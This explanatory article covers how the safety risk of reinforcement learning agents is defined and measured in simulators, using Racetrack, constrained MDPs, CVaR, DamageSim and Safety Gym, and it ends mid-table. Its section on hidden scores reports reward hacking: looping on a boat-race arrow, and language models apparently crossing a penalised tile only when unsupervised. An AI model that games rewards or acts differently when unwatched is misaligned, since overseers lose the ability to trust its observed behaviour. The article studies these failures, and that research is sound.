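# Measuring the safety risk of reinforcement learning agents in controllable simulation environments

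## Agents, simulators and the probability of an unsafe run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to train controllers for robots, drones and vehicles, and more recently to train software agents that browse the web or call other programs. A wrong action in these settings can do real damage, so anyone planning to deploy a trained agent needs to know how likely it is to do something unsafe, under which conditions, and how certain the answer is.

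Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs a score for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Engineers test a policy in a simulator, a program that stands in for the world by taking the agent's action and returning the next situation. One complete simulated attempt is a run, also called an episode, rollout or trajectory. If 40 runs out of 1,000 end in a crash, the obvious estimate of the crash probability is 4%. Statistical theory describes how far off such an estimate can be, but the probability being estimated first needs a formal definition, which is easiest to follow with an example.

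### Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. Researchers in automated planning adopted it as a test problem, and researchers in software verification later borrowed it from them. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) uses it to study trained networks. The method estimates the probability of an event from sampled runs of the network in a formal model.

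The track is a grid in which some cells are walls, starting positions or goals. The car has a position (x, y) and a velocity (dx, dy), the number of cells it moves per step in each direction. At every step the agent picks one of nine accelerations, which raise or lower each velocity component by one or leave it unchanged. The car then moves according to its new velocity. It crashes if it leaves the grid or its path crosses a wall cell, and it succeeds if its path crosses a goal cell. The whole path has to be checked because a fast car could otherwise jump over a thin wall. To imitate a slippery road, the model makes each acceleration fail with a fixed probability, which Gros and colleagues set to 20% in most of their experiments. When an acceleration fails, the car keeps its old velocity.

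This problem is much simpler than real driving. There is no other traffic, the weather never changes, and the agent always has the car's exact position and speed. Gros and colleagues state these restrictions. The problem is useful because every rule is explicit, so a question about safety has a definite answer.

The same experiments show how weakly reward and safety can be related. The network received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of between 20 and 50 for a crash. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so reaching the goal on the fiftieth step was worth about 61 at the start. Gros and colleagues chose these numbers because they made training work. With heavier penalties the policies learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with lighter ones they learned to crash quickly. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of how bad a crash is. CPEC's *Deep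 Statistical Model Checking*, a project page on this line of work, adds that training maximises the average reward, which can be high even if the policy handles some rare, critical situation badly. A good training score therefore cannot replace a direct measurement of the probability of a crash.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The formal object behind Racetrack, and behind most of reinforcement learning, is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the definition that Gros and colleagues use, it has four parts:

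- a set of states S, the situations that can occur;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T, which gives, for each state s and each action a available there, the probability of every possible next state;
- a starting state.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. This holds in Racetrack because position and velocity together contain everything that matters for the next move.

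A small Racetrack example that can be worked by hand shows how the parts fit together. A car is moving forward at one cell per step in a corridor one cell wide, with one free cell between it and a wall. To avoid hitting the wall, the car must brake successfully at least once in its next two steps, and each attempt fails with probability 0.2. Six of the nine accelerations would steer it towards the side walls, so only braking, coasting and speeding up are worth considering. We call the present state "far" and the state one cell further on, still moving, "near".

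| State | Action | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| far | brake | stopped 0.8, near 0.2 |
| far | coast | near 1 |
| far | speed up | crashed 0.8, near 0.2 |
| near | brake | stopped 0.8, crashed 0.2 |
| near | coast | crashed 1 |
| near | speed up | crashed 1 |

Each run starts in the state "far" and, to keep the example short, ends as soon as the car stops or crashes. With these rules, the table defines a complete MDP. We can't yet calculate the probability of a crash because we haven't specified how the agent chooses its actions.

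A policy that brakes in both "far" and "near" leaves one row for each of these moving states and removes the other four. The action in each state is now fixed and only the transitions are left to chance, so the process is a Markov chain. If π(s) is the action that policy π prescribes in state s, the chain moves from s to its next state with the probabilities T(s, π(s)). *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) calls this the induced chain. The construction is the same whether the policy is two lines long or a large network.

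Only one path in the chain leads to a crash. The first attempt to brake must fail, which puts the car in "near", and then the second must fail too. Each attempt fails with probability 0.2, so the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The car stops at the first attempt with probability 0.8 and at the second with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the three probabilities add up to 1.

Other policies give other chains. If the policy coasts first and brakes second, the car crashes with probability 0.2. If it speeds up first and then brakes, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The second term covers the case in which a slippery road stops the car from speeding up, but the car then fails to brake. The probability of an unsafe run therefore depends on both the policy and the MDP. No policy can reduce it below 0.04 from this position. If 4% is too high, the car has to enter the corridor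 more slowly, which depends on decisions made several steps earlier.

A network may give its highest score to an action that is not available in the current state, so the analyst has to decide what happens then. Gros and colleagues send the run to a "stalled" state, so the error is visible. The software that Gross uses substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. If a network makes such mistakes, the two conventions produce different chains from the same weights, and possibly different crash probabilities.

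The other complication is that the Markov restriction often fails. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the environments in which researchers train and test agents in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, and noted that many modern ones violate the restriction, especially those that involve language, memory or tools. For example, the result of a web agent's next click may depend on something it typed twenty pages ago. The standard solution is to include the history in the state. Gros and colleagues do this to allow for policies that depend on the past, building a chain whose states are whole sequences of earlier states. The probability of an unsafe run still means the same thing, but the number of states grows enormously, which makes any method that has to list them all much harder to use.

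### What the probability refers to

The braking car always started in the same place, but real tests vary the start and much else, so the definition must allow for this. Luo and colleagues distinguish an environment, which consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, from a task, which adds the reward, the distribution of starting states and the horizon, or time limit. Once training is over, the probability of an unsafe run depends on the starting distribution and the horizon but not on the reward.

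Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, give a definition of this kind for controllers of a cart with a pole balanced on it and of a small four-rotor drone. They define a scenario as a starting state together with the whole sequence of disturbances that the system will meet, such as pushes, sensor noise or actuator faults. The scenario distribution fixes how likely each scenario is. For a policy π, a scenario distribution D and a horizon of H steps, the violation probability can then be written as

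p = Pr( the run of π under a scenario drawn from D contains the unsafe event within H steps ).

In their set-up, the policy and the simulated physics are deterministic, so the only randomness is in which scenario is drawn. The scenario determines whether the run is safe, and p is the total probability of the scenarios that lead to an unsafe run. This description agrees with one that uses a Markov chain with random transitions at every step. For the braking car, a scenario specifies which braking attempts would work: both (0.64), only the first (0.16), only the second (0.16) or neither (0.04). Under the policy that brakes twice, the car crashes only when neither attempt would work.

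The result is sensitive to each ingredient. If half of the runs start in "far" and half in "near", where the crash probability is 0.2, the violation probability rises from 0.04 to 0.12 with no change to the car, the road or the policy. If the runs start in "far" and last only one step, the probability is zero because the car cannot reach the wall in that time. A statement such as "the agent is unsafe in 4% of runs" therefore means little without knowing where the runs started and how long they lasted. Some analyses set no time limit. Gross, for example, asks for the probability that the agent *eventually* collides, which for an agent in continuous operation can be far higher than the probability of a collision within an hour.

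One can either estimate p from sampled runs or, given a full model of manageable size, compute it numerically. The braking car calculation used the second method, and Gross uses it for larger models with the program Storm.

### Probability, severity and exposure

Risk depends on the consequences of a violation as well as its probability. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding text of risk analysis, proposed that a risk analysis should answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? It defines risk as the full set of answers, a list of scenarios each with its likelihood and damage. Later legal and engineering definitions keep likelihood and damage. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

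There is less agreement on how to combine probability and severity. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets out a common convention, which is to multiply them to give an expected loss, with the probability generally expressed per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose the braking car enters the corridor 50 times a year and each crash costs €10,000. With a violation probability of 0.04 per run, it will crash twice a year on average, for an expected loss of €20,000. A second car has the same policy and violation probability but enters the corridor only once in five years, carrying a load that makes a crash cost €2.5 million. Its expected loss is also €20,000 a year, yet few operators would regard the two situations as equivalent.

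The third quantity in the example is the number of times a year that the situation comes up. A simulator can supply this number only if somebody has measured it and built it into the scenario distribution. Car makers assess it separately under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, and do not multiply it by the other quantities. O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* explains that engineers estimate probability of occurrence and severity separately, then combine them with controllability to get a safety level, which determines the requirements that apply. The consultancy Kugler Maag describes the three criteria as the severity of a possible injury, the exposure (how frequently the driving situation arises) and the controllability (whether someone can still manage the situation and avert injury). The braking car's 0.04 is closest to controllability,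 with the policy in the driver's place, and it takes the dangerous situation as given.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated two meanings of "probability" that are easily confused here. They used "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. In their terms, the violation probability is a frequency. It depends on the policy and the simulated world, not on how sure an analyst is of its value after 100 or 100,000 runs.

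### Why simulate, and what simulation leaves open

In principle, one could estimate the violation probability with real vehicles on real roads, but this would be dangerous and slow. At 0.04 per run, 1,000 trials of the braking car would mean about 40 crashes. When Gros and colleagues trained a policy that always began on the starting line of a ring-shaped track, the car first reached the goal after about 17,000 runs. At a minute each, those runs would take nearly twelve days of non-stop driving. Starting each run at a random point on the track solved the problem, which is easy in a simulator, whereas somebody would have to move a real car to each new position. Testers would also have to repeat the trials after every round of retraining, because each new policy produces a new Markov chain, to which the old results may not apply.

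Curcio and colleagues observe, however, that policies trained purely in simulation frequently prove unsafe or unreliable on physical hardware. The difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and in the real system is known as the sim-to-real gap. They also note that the conclusions of testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones. Kaplan and Garrick met a similar objection in a debate over nuclear reactors, where a critic worried less about the accidents on the analysts' list than about those that nobody had thought of. They granted the point and proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and assigning it a probability based on the available evidence. A simulator has no such category, because it can only produce scenarios that its builders made possible.

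Even a scenario on the list can have the wrong probability. The figure of 0.04 is correct only if the two attempts to brake fail independently, which the rules of Racetrack guarantee. On a real road, one patch of ice might cover both cells. If the second attempt always failed when the first did, the car would crash with probability 0.2, five times the simulated figure, even though each attempt would still fail as often as in the model. More runs of the same simulator would not reveal the error, because they would only bring the estimate closer to 0.04.

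## How unsafe behaviour is defined and scored

In Racetrack, the unsafe event is a crash, and the rules specify exactly when one happens. Most tasks have no predefined unsafe event. A household robot can crack a glass while putting it on a shelf, and an electric car can run out of battery in a tunnel. Someone has to decide which of these outcomes count as unsafe, whether some count more than others, and how to score a run numerically. Researchers use several definitions, and whether a policy looks safe can depend on which one they choose.

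### Reward, cost and the constrained MDP

Engineers often begin by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Gross objects that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a limit on their probability. If reaching the goal earns 100 and a crash loses 50, a fast policy that reaches the goal in 90% of runs and crashes in 10% averages 85. A cautious policy that never crashes but runs out of time in 20% of runs averages 80, so training favours the fast one. A penalty above 100 would favour the cautious policy in this case, but the right size depends on which policies are possible, and Gros and colleagues found that heavy penalties produced cars that stood still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, adds that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during training.

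The usual remedy is to keep harm in a separate account. At each step the simulator records a cost c, which is zero if nothing unsafe happens and positive otherwise, and the costs of a run add up to a total C. A constrained MDP is an MDP with such a cost and a limit d. The training problem becomes

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where R is the total reward of a run and E denotes the average over all possible runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied this formula on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, each step costs one point for every kind of violation under way. In its running tasks, each step above a speed limit costs one point. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps and the limit d is 25.

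A limit on expected damage constrains only the average across runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which adds one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right, after which neither accumulates. If expected damage may not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5, but a sixth of its runs have no damage and about a third have more than 5, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33.

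The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, the policies used have an *expected* cost within the limit. Individual runs may still exceed it.

A constraint can also require C to stay within the limit with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among seven common formulations and notes that such constraints usually lower the reward. Sometimes no policy can meet them. The braking car, for example, crashes with probability 0.04 even under the safest policy.

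### Two policies with the same expected cost

Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every run. Policy B incurs a cost of 100 in one run in a hundred and nothing in the others.

| Measure | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any cost | Pr(C > 0) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of exceeding a limit of 25 | Pr(C > 25) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | CVaR₀.₁ | 1 | 10 |
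| Average of the worst 1% of runs | CVaR₀.₀₁ | 1 | 100 |

A and B have the same expected cost. If any cost counts as a violation, B is a hundred times safer, but if only a total above 25 counts, only B commits violations. The choice depends on what the points represent. Most people would want A if one point represented a scuffed bumper and a hundred points a broken leg, but A would be useless if a single point meant that the robot had touched a sterile surface.

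The last two rows use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimise it for a portfolio of investments. It has the formula

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }.

For policy B and α = 0.1, the minimum lies at ν = 0 and equals 1/0.1 = 10. Counting gives the same answer, because the worst ten runs in a hundred are one with cost 100 and nine with cost 0, which average 10. Some works, including *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), let α stand for the rest of the distribution, so their CVaR₀.₉ is CVaR₀.₁ here. The same paper explains that value at risk, an older measure equal to the cost at the edge of the tail, is weaker because it ignores how large the losses beyond that edge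 are. At the 90% mark, value at risk is 1 for A and 0 for B, so it does not reflect B's disasters.

The difference between mean and tail is large in practice. Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each finished policy 100 times. Across the nine combinations they tried, the worst 10% of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cost limit. In eight of the nine, the mean was also over the limit, so reporting the mean alone would have exposed the problem. In the ninth, the mean was within the limit at 19, but the tail was 139. A later experiment on a box-pushing task gave a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. Each training run's tail figure comes from only ten runs of the policy, so the exact values are rough, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much. On the running tasks, however, several methods kept even the worst 10% of runs within the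 limit.

### Events and the order in which they happen

The violation probability is the chance of at least one unsafe step, regardless of how many occur or how severe they are. Wachi and colleagues call an upper limit ξ on this probability a joint chance constraint. They note that it is difficult to train under directly, because the probability does not split into a sum of one term per step. The common workaround is to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below ξ instead. That number is the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe, and the violation probability can't exceed this sum, so it also stays below ξ.

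*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost. With T + 1 steps in a run and a permitted violation probability δ, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1). The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If its expected value is at most zero, the violation probability is at most δ. The paper points out that the converse fails. If policy B's cost of 100 represents 100 unsafe steps in a single bad run, its violation probability is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1. With δ set to 0.01, this method would therefore reject policy B even though it meets the limit. The guarantee also becomes approximate when training discounts future costs, as it usually does. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash on step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a crash at the start.

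Many requirements involve the order of events as well as their occurrence. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for such requirements. Gross gives two examples for a robot on its way to a goal:

- P≤0.01(◇ collision): the probability that the robot *eventually* collides is at most 0.01.
- P≥0.99(¬collision U goal): with probability at least 0.99, the robot does not collide *until* it reaches the goal.

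The second property is false in any run that never reaches the goal, but true in a run that reaches the goal and crashes only afterwards. A third operator, □ ("always"), can be defined using the first, because a run always avoids collisions exactly when it does not eventually have one.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) turns a logical requirement that a condition always hold into a cost that is zero in every state where the condition holds and positive elsewhere. A run satisfies the requirement exactly when its total cost C is zero, so the requirement becomes a lower limit on Pr(C = 0). During training, the total cost is more informative than a pass or fail because it also shows how often the violation occurred.

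### Horizon, scenarios and the end of a run

All of these measures, like the braking car's violation probability, depend on the horizon and the scenario distribution. An agent with a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step crashes in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. A PCTL property can include the horizon. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) writes the probability of a collision within the first 100 steps as P(F≤100 collision), where F is another symbol for "eventually".

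The scenario distribution matters as much. Tetteh and Fleming repeated a navigation experiment with the same training settings but different numbers of hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst 10% of runs rose from 41 to 82 to 177. They used a single training seed, and a test with two hazards did not fit the trend, so the exact curve is unreliable. Still, a cost figure for this task is hard to interpret without knowing the number of hazards.

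The rule for ending a run also affects the measured cost. Suppose each step of contact with a wall adds 1 to the cost. Policy A's robot brushes the wall once in every run, while policy B's gets stuck against it for 100 steps in one run out of 100 and otherwise never touches it. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 per run. If every run stops at first contact, A's expected cost is still 1 but B's falls to 0.01, though neither robot has changed. Stopping also affects what the agent learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) explains that an agent whose run ends at a violation loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, which gives it an incentive to stay safe.

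### Four hard cases

An agent that stands still can have an expected cost of zero, a violation probability of zero and no cost even in its worst runs. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training can lead to this kind of policy. Their robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond, and if the incentive to avoid the water is too strong, it learns a path so cautious that it never arrives. Such a policy fails the "until" property, which requires the agent to reach the goal. It is more informative to split the runs into those that reach the goal safely, those that crash first and those that do neither, which for an idle agent gives 0, 0 and 1. Tetteh and Fleming deal with the problem by comparing safety only between policies with similar reward. Some of their idle agents were still unsafe.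 On one navigation task, stronger penalties drove the reward towards zero, while the worst 10% of runs still had a cost above 130. Standing still is safe for the small car in Safety-Gymnasium, but it would not be on a motorway.

A near miss poses the opposite problem, because the run looks safe but came close to an accident. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates states that satisfy every constraint now from states that will keep satisfying them under the current policy. The braking car in the state "near" is in the first group, but it is not in the second if its next attempt to brake will fail. One solution is to count near misses. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) computes the probability of a near mid-air collision between aircraft. Near misses are easier to measure than crashes because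 they are more frequent, but the ratio between them depends on the policy. The car that brakes twice enters "near" in 20% of runs and crashes in 4%. A car that brakes in "far" and coasts in "near" also enters "near" in 20% of runs, but it crashes in all of those runs.

Harm can build up gradually even when no single step is unsafe. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the battery's capacity until it reaches a charger. Expressing this requires a limit on the total rather than on each step. Wachi and colleagues show how to convert a limit on the total into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget. If the state includes that budget, exhausting it can be treated like any other violation, with its own probability.

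No formula can score harm that the simulator does not record. If the simulator does not model temperature, a robot that leaves a plastic toy on a hot stove has a cost of zero. This is usual in household robotics, where most simulators check only whether the robot has achieved its goal.

### OopsieVerse: scoring damage to objects

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, tried to fill this gap for robots that handle household objects. Their software, DamageSim, plugs into two existing simulators and gives the robot and each tracked object a health score that starts at 100. At every step it subtracts any mechanical, thermal or fluid damage. An object made of several rigid parts has the health of its worst part. The mechanical formula is

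damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0),

where the load is a weighted sum of two kinds of contact force: those along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which are typical of impacts, and those across it, which are typical of squeezing. The threshold and the factor Λ describe how fragile the object is. A plate has a threshold of 50 and a factor of 10, so an impact with a load of 56 costs it 60 points. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a factor of 100, and a load of 16 destroys it. Thermal damage grows in the same way with the number of degrees outside a safe range, and fluid damage with the amount of liquid touching the object.

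Balaji and colleagues then built 32 tasks, most of which have a tempting shortcut that achieves the goal but risks breaking something. They tested GR00T, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, without training it further for these tasks. Five of their eight results show the range:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
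| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

A benchmark that recorded only completion would rate the robot's door-opening as excellent. The last row shows a weakness in the safe-completion rate, which ignores damage in failed runs. Every successful run was free of damage, so average health in the failed runs must have been about 12 to bring the overall average down to 29. A robot that failed those runs without damage would have the same safe-completion rate of 20%. The samples are also small. The paper gives 30 runs per task, although the percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 better.

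In the reinforcement learning experiments, a robot arm held a plate above a counter and had to put it down on a target, with a reward that grew as the plate got closer. Trained on this reward alone, the arm learned to drop the plate, which closes the distance quickly, and almost none of its runs were safe. When Balaji and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the damage from the reward, over 80% of runs ended with the plate in place and intact. This is still a penalty, with the drawback that Gross describes, but it is based on a physical estimate of harm. They also tried two tasks on a real robot arm, using policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. Filtering out the demonstrations that damaged something cut unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15% of 20 trials. A real wineglass has no health score, so the experimenters had to judge these trials by visible damage.

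DamageSim's scores depend on fragility thresholds that someone has to set by hand for each object. A load just below the threshold counts as no damage however often it recurs, so the formula misses wear and fatigue. Only one of the two simulators models heat and liquids, so a drenched laptop keeps its full health in the other. The scores cover damage to the robot and the objects around it, but not harm to people.

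### The case for simple cost signals

Scoring one point per violation has practical advantages, though it looks crude against this background. First, it makes results easier to compare. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained MDP as the field's standard formalism, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, supplied shared tasks for comparing algorithms. Two laboratories that use the same cost function and limit can compare results directly, which is harder if each has set its own fragility table.

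The other advantage of a total cost is that it is easier to train with. It has the same mathematical form as a total reward, so algorithms that learn to predict one can learn to predict the other. A richer measure is of little use during training if no algorithm can optimise it reliably. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 22 representative works on expected total cost and only four on the joint chance constraint.

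Many real safety requirements, such as avoiding uncomfortable manoeuvres in a car, are partly subjective, and Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, consider it impractical to write down costs that capture them all. They instead study learning the cost from people's judgements about which of two runs is safer. One violation often sets off others, as when a robot that has hit an obstacle stays in a dangerous spot, so the distribution of true costs has a long tail produced by very bad runs. The standard statistical model for learning from comparisons can rank the runs correctly and still miss this tail. It then underestimates the expected cost, and a dangerous policy appears to be within the cost limit. Li and colleagues correct for this by pushing the learned costs of unsafe runs further above the limit.

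Much of the disagreement goes away if training and the safety report can use different measures. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies trained under a limit on expected cost, and calculated the mean, the tail and the reward from the same 100 runs. An analyst who records the cost of every step and the outcome of every run can later calculate any of the measures above, including the probability of reaching the goal without a violation.

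## What can be varied in a simulator, and how that serves training and testing

All of these measures summarise a batch of runs, and an experimenter has far more control over those runs in a simulator than on a road. A test driver can choose the route but can't produce a gust of wind at a particular bend or repeat a moment exactly. A simulator is controllable to the extent that the experimenter can set its conditions, observe everything that happens in it and return it to an earlier state.

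### Settings, seeds and saved states

The main controls, with Racetrack as the example, are these:

| Control | In Racetrack | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | position and speed of the car | risk from a chosen situation |
| Random seed | which accelerations fail | exact repeats, fair comparisons |
| Physical parameters | how often accelerations fail | the effect of one factor |
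| Disturbances | a brake failure at a chosen step | behaviour under stress |
| Hazards and other agents | extra walls, a second car | how risk grows with clutter or traffic |
| The agent's observations | exact or blurred position | how far safety depends on the sensors |
| Exact reset | return to the state "near" | many outcomes of the same moment |
| Access to the full state | true position, even if the agent can't see it | reliable scoring |

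A seed is the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator. The same seed produces the same chance events, so an engineer can replay a crash. Testing two cars on the same seeds also makes the comparison fairer. Suppose one car brakes twice and crashes only if both attempts fail, while another coasts and then brakes, and both are run on the same 1,000 seeds. The coasting car crashes whenever the second attempt would fail, which includes every seed on which the first car crashes. The difference between their crash rates, 0.16 on average, therefore varies less from batch to batch than it would with separate seeds, and about a third fewer runs give the same precision. This method fails if the program draws a random number only when a car brakes, because the coasting car would then use its first number on its second step, and the two cars would no longer face the same chance events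 at each step.

Changing one setting while the rest stay fixed shows what that setting contributes. For the car that brakes twice, doubling the failure rate of the brakes to 0.4 raises the crash probability from 0.04 to 0.16. Starting one cell nearer the wall, with the original failure rate, raises it to 0.20. Making both changes raises it to 0.40, more than the 0.32 predicted by adding the two separate increases. Tests that change one factor at a time can miss such combined effects.

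*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) gives experimenters several of these controls in a set of robot-control tasks. The software can apply the same disturbance repeatedly to the motor commands, the sensor readings or the robot's inertia. It also lets experimenters inspect the equations of motion, which are hidden in the code of most simulators.

Exact reset is useful for studying near misses. An experimenter can restore a near-miss state 1,000 times, with fresh random numbers each time, and count how many runs end in a crash. Gros and colleagues started runs this way from all over the Racetrack map to see where their policies were dangerous.

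### A hidden score beside the reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses access to the full state to separate what an agent is rewarded for from what its designer wants. Its puzzles are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which reaching the goal usually earns 50 points and each step loses one. Each puzzle also has a performance score that only the experimenter can see. In some puzzles the reward and the score are identical, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a changed map. In others they differ, as they would if the designer had forgotten to specify something.

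In one of the puzzles, a box blocks the agent's way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this puzzle and reports the scores. If the agent pushes the box straight ahead, the box jams in a corner, and the agent gets a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. If it takes a detour and pushes the box sideways, so that it could still move the box back, it gets 43 on both. The agent can see the two points it loses for the detour's two extra steps, but not the ten-point penalty for jamming the box.

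Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned high rewards but poor hidden scores on the box puzzle and three others. In a boat race that rewarded agents for entering arrow-marked cells in the right direction, the agents moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The test is arguably unfair because the reward did not depend on completing laps, and Leike and colleagues accept that the algorithms did what they were built to do. The result is better evidence about reward functions than about those two algorithms, because extensive training on a faulty reward does not correct it.

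Nine years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grids to text and tested language models on them. One puzzle has a tile on the short route to the goal. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score by 30 points, but lowers the reward by 30 only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the runs. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged a reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13. Crossing the tile in every run, supervised or not, would produce the same 15-point gap.

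Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller open models on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score, with no such gap between them. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The gap is again about 15, but a reward of 40 is too high for an agent that the supervisor keeps punishing. The figures fit a policy that goes round the tile when supervised and crosses it when unsupervised, although the run stopped before training had fully settled. In the boat race, the two largest models converged on the back-and-forth trick, with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

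An agent can get a good hidden score by accident. In another puzzle, which tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, the large reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as the puzzle allows. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it. The behaviour was right, but the model's reason for it would disappear if the tile looked different, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

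### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Simulating robots requires continuous motion and physics, which grid worlds lack. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to provide both. In its 18 benchmark environments, a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards. The simulator draws a new layout at the start of every run, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one path. Ray and colleagues also trained algorithms that ignore safety constraints, to check that the tasks were not safe by default. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later added running tasks with a speed limit.

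These suites run on ordinary processors and are slow. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt and extended several of the tasks on a version of the MuJoCo physics engine that simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics card. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulation steps per second, depending on the task, while CRAX peaked at about 340,000 on a running humanoid and about a million on two simpler tasks. At the highest of these speeds for each suite, a million test runs of 1,000 steps each would take about 14 hours in Safety-Gymnasium and 17 minutes in CRAX.

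Simulation speed also affects how well researchers can compare training methods, because it limits how many times they can repeat each training. Training the same algorithm twice with different seeds gives two different policies, sometimes very different ones. Tomilin and colleagues repeated each training up to 20 times and measured the uncertainty of the average final score. With two repeats, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average on either side. With three it extended 40%, and with five 22%. On two tasks the interval from three repeats was narrower than the one from 20, because the early runs happened to give similar scores. These intervals describe the training method, so more repeats would not give someone about to deploy one particular policy the violation probability they need for that policy.

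### Training with costs, curricula and random worlds

A separate cost signal lets the training algorithm set the price of unsafe behaviour itself. The usual approach, called Lagrangian after the mathematical technique behind it, maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

where d is the cost limit and λ is a weight that changes during training. After each batch of runs with average cost Ĉ, the algorithm replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size. Costs above the limit make λ grow until the policy becomes more careful. Costs below it make λ shrink, and the policy can pursue more reward.

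Tomilin and colleagues compared this with other methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25. They counted how often each method stayed within the limit and how often it had the highest reward among the methods that did. The table shows five of their eight methods.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Best safe reward, of 24 | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
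| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts its weight | 2 | 96% |
| P3O | raises a penalty while cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
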